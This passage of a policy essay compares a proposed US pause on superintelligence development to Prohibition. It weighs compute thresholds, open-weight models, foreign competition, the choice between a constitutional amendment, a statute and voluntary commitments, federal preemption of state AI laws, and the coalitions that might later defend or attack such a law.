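The threshold would get easier to evade, however. If better methods cut the operations needed to train the same system to a third each year, it would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. A hundred chips could do that in a little over four months, and the training run would fall below the threshold. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more and smaller developers under the law each time.

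Models that people can download are a harder problem. Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish such models, and no government can recall the copies. The best of these models trail the leading American ones by some months. A law against possessing them would face the same difficulty as the Volstead Act, because millions of people could break it at home.

An American ban also would not bind foreign developers. If they trailed by nine months and kept working at the same pace while American companies paused for two years, they would end up fifteen months beyond the level at which the Americans stopped. But they would probably slow down somewhat, since they use American-designed chips and learn from American models.

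The sponsors would respond by seeking international agreements and using export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Trump has described AI as a race with China that the United States must win. A developer abroad can send a model across the world in a few hours, whereas liquor smugglers had to carry bottles over a border.

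The number of AI users is less of a problem for such a law than it looks. More than a billion people use AI, far more than the number of Americans who drank in 1920, but most of them would lose nothing at first if companies stopped training stronger models, because they could keep using the current ones. They would be affected if the law also covered models already in service, so how broadly it is written largely determines whether enforcement would involve a few companies or the general public.

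AI would be easier to police than liquor, but a superintelligence ban would need much stricter compliance to succeed. Prohibition apparently reduced drinking despite widespread violations. If the sponsors are right about the danger, a single company that secretly built a superintelligence could defeat the ban's purpose.

### Would legislators keep supporting it?

Many of the politicians who had voted dry out of fear of the League abandoned Prohibition within months of the public turning against it. There are some signs that support for an AI law could be similarly shallow. Fortune reports that possible presidential candidates rushed to publish AI plans in September 2026 to show that they took the issue seriously. In the same month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders to hold a vote on an AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment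 on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the mood as panic.

Politicians who act in a panic may still be sincere, and Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for a recorded vote. But members' votes on the new department's budget several years later would be a better test of their commitment, because a member who had lost interest could cut that budget without ever voting against AI safety.

The study of flip-flopping senators by Bouton and colleagues suggests that senators would support a law demanded by a minority of voters most reliably in the last two years of their terms. The law would be safer if it did not depend on a favorable vote every year.

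### Amendment, statute or promise

The drys chose an amendment because a later legislature could repeal a statute too easily. Supporters of an AI law have three main options.

| Form | How to adopt it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then 38 of the 50 states | Another amendment |
| Federal statute | A majority in both houses, usually with sixty votes in the Senate, and the president's signature; or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Another statute, lax enforcement or a cut in funding |
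| Voluntary commitment | The companies' agreement | A company's decision to stop |

A constitutional amendment would be a poor way to regulate AI. A later Congress could still weaken the definitions by an ordinary vote, as with Prohibition, and the amendment itself would be hard to correct if the technology changed.

A statute is more realistic than an amendment, but the president could veto it. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want strong AI rules while the administration prefers a light touch. Londono sees this as a chance to pass a mild law. Overriding a Trump veto of a strict law would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Supporters would need the same majorities as for an amendment, but a later Congress could repeal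 the law more easily. A veto is not certain, since Reuters reported in November 2026 that Trump did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China.

The sponsors have tried to make their restrictions last by writing them to stay in force by default. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed a safety law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would end only if that law expressly ended it. The pause in the superintelligence bill would also continue until the new department was ready.

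This partly solves the problem of neglect, because a president who refused to staff the department would leave the pause in force. But that president would also oversee the prosecutors, who might ignore violations. The president could also appoint people friendly to the industry, who could write loose rules and end the pause within months. Political appointments weakened the enforcement of Prohibition too.

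Voluntary commitments are the quickest to make. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Despite its title, the Accord concerns AI in general. Trump had said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. So voters who hear about a ban on superintelligence may now have even less idea what it covers.

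Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Amodei says the Accord also favored steps similar to placing evaluators inside companies. These are real changes, and companies sometimes go further. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Casar objects that letting companies act on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

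The Accord could serve as a draft for a statute. It could also make a statute seem unnecessary, as local option may have done for statewide bans.

### Federal override of state laws

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. Much of the AI industry wants Congress to do this for AI, so that companies follow one set of rules instead of up to fifty.

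Proposals to block state AI laws have become shorter over time. The ban that senators voted to remove in 2025 would have lasted ten years. Amodei objected that this was far too long for such a fast-moving technology and could leave nobody in charge, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In September 2025 House members introduced a bill with a temporary freeze, according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

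The industry has a reasonable argument. Rules that differ from state to state cost money, and a state may write them badly. National security and foreign competition are also federal matters.

Supporters of regulation would be taking a risk, because they would give up existing state laws immediately in return for federal rules that officials still had to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a framework proposed by OpenAI describes the override of state law in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk or the institutions that would assess it. Anthropic's position is safer in this respect, because it would keep state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strict as the company's own proposal.

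In the League's day, federal law protected states with strict liquor laws. The Twenty-first Amendment ended national Prohibition but kept the ban on shipping liquor into dry states, so a state could stay dry. If Congress overrode state AI laws and later weakened its own, the country would have no state laws to fall back on until the states passed them again.

### Who would organize afterwards?

Prohibition gave brewers and distillers a strong reason to organize against it, and no legal industry gained much by defending it. A permanent ban on advanced AI could create the same imbalance. The AI industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, already plans to return in 2028. If a recession followed a long pause, opponents could blame the pause, much as the wets used the Depression to argue for repeal.

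A system of charters would probably create more defenders than Prohibition had. Companies that had paid for audits and obtained approval would not want a less careful rival to avoid those costs. Evaluators and the department's staff would also depend on the law. The League never had an industry that could profit from obeying the Volstead Act.

Chartered companies might defend the law mainly because it kept out competitors, while persuading the department to approve whatever they wanted to build. Outside pressure would have to come from people who cared about safety and had no business at stake, and they are the people most likely to stop giving money once a law has passed.
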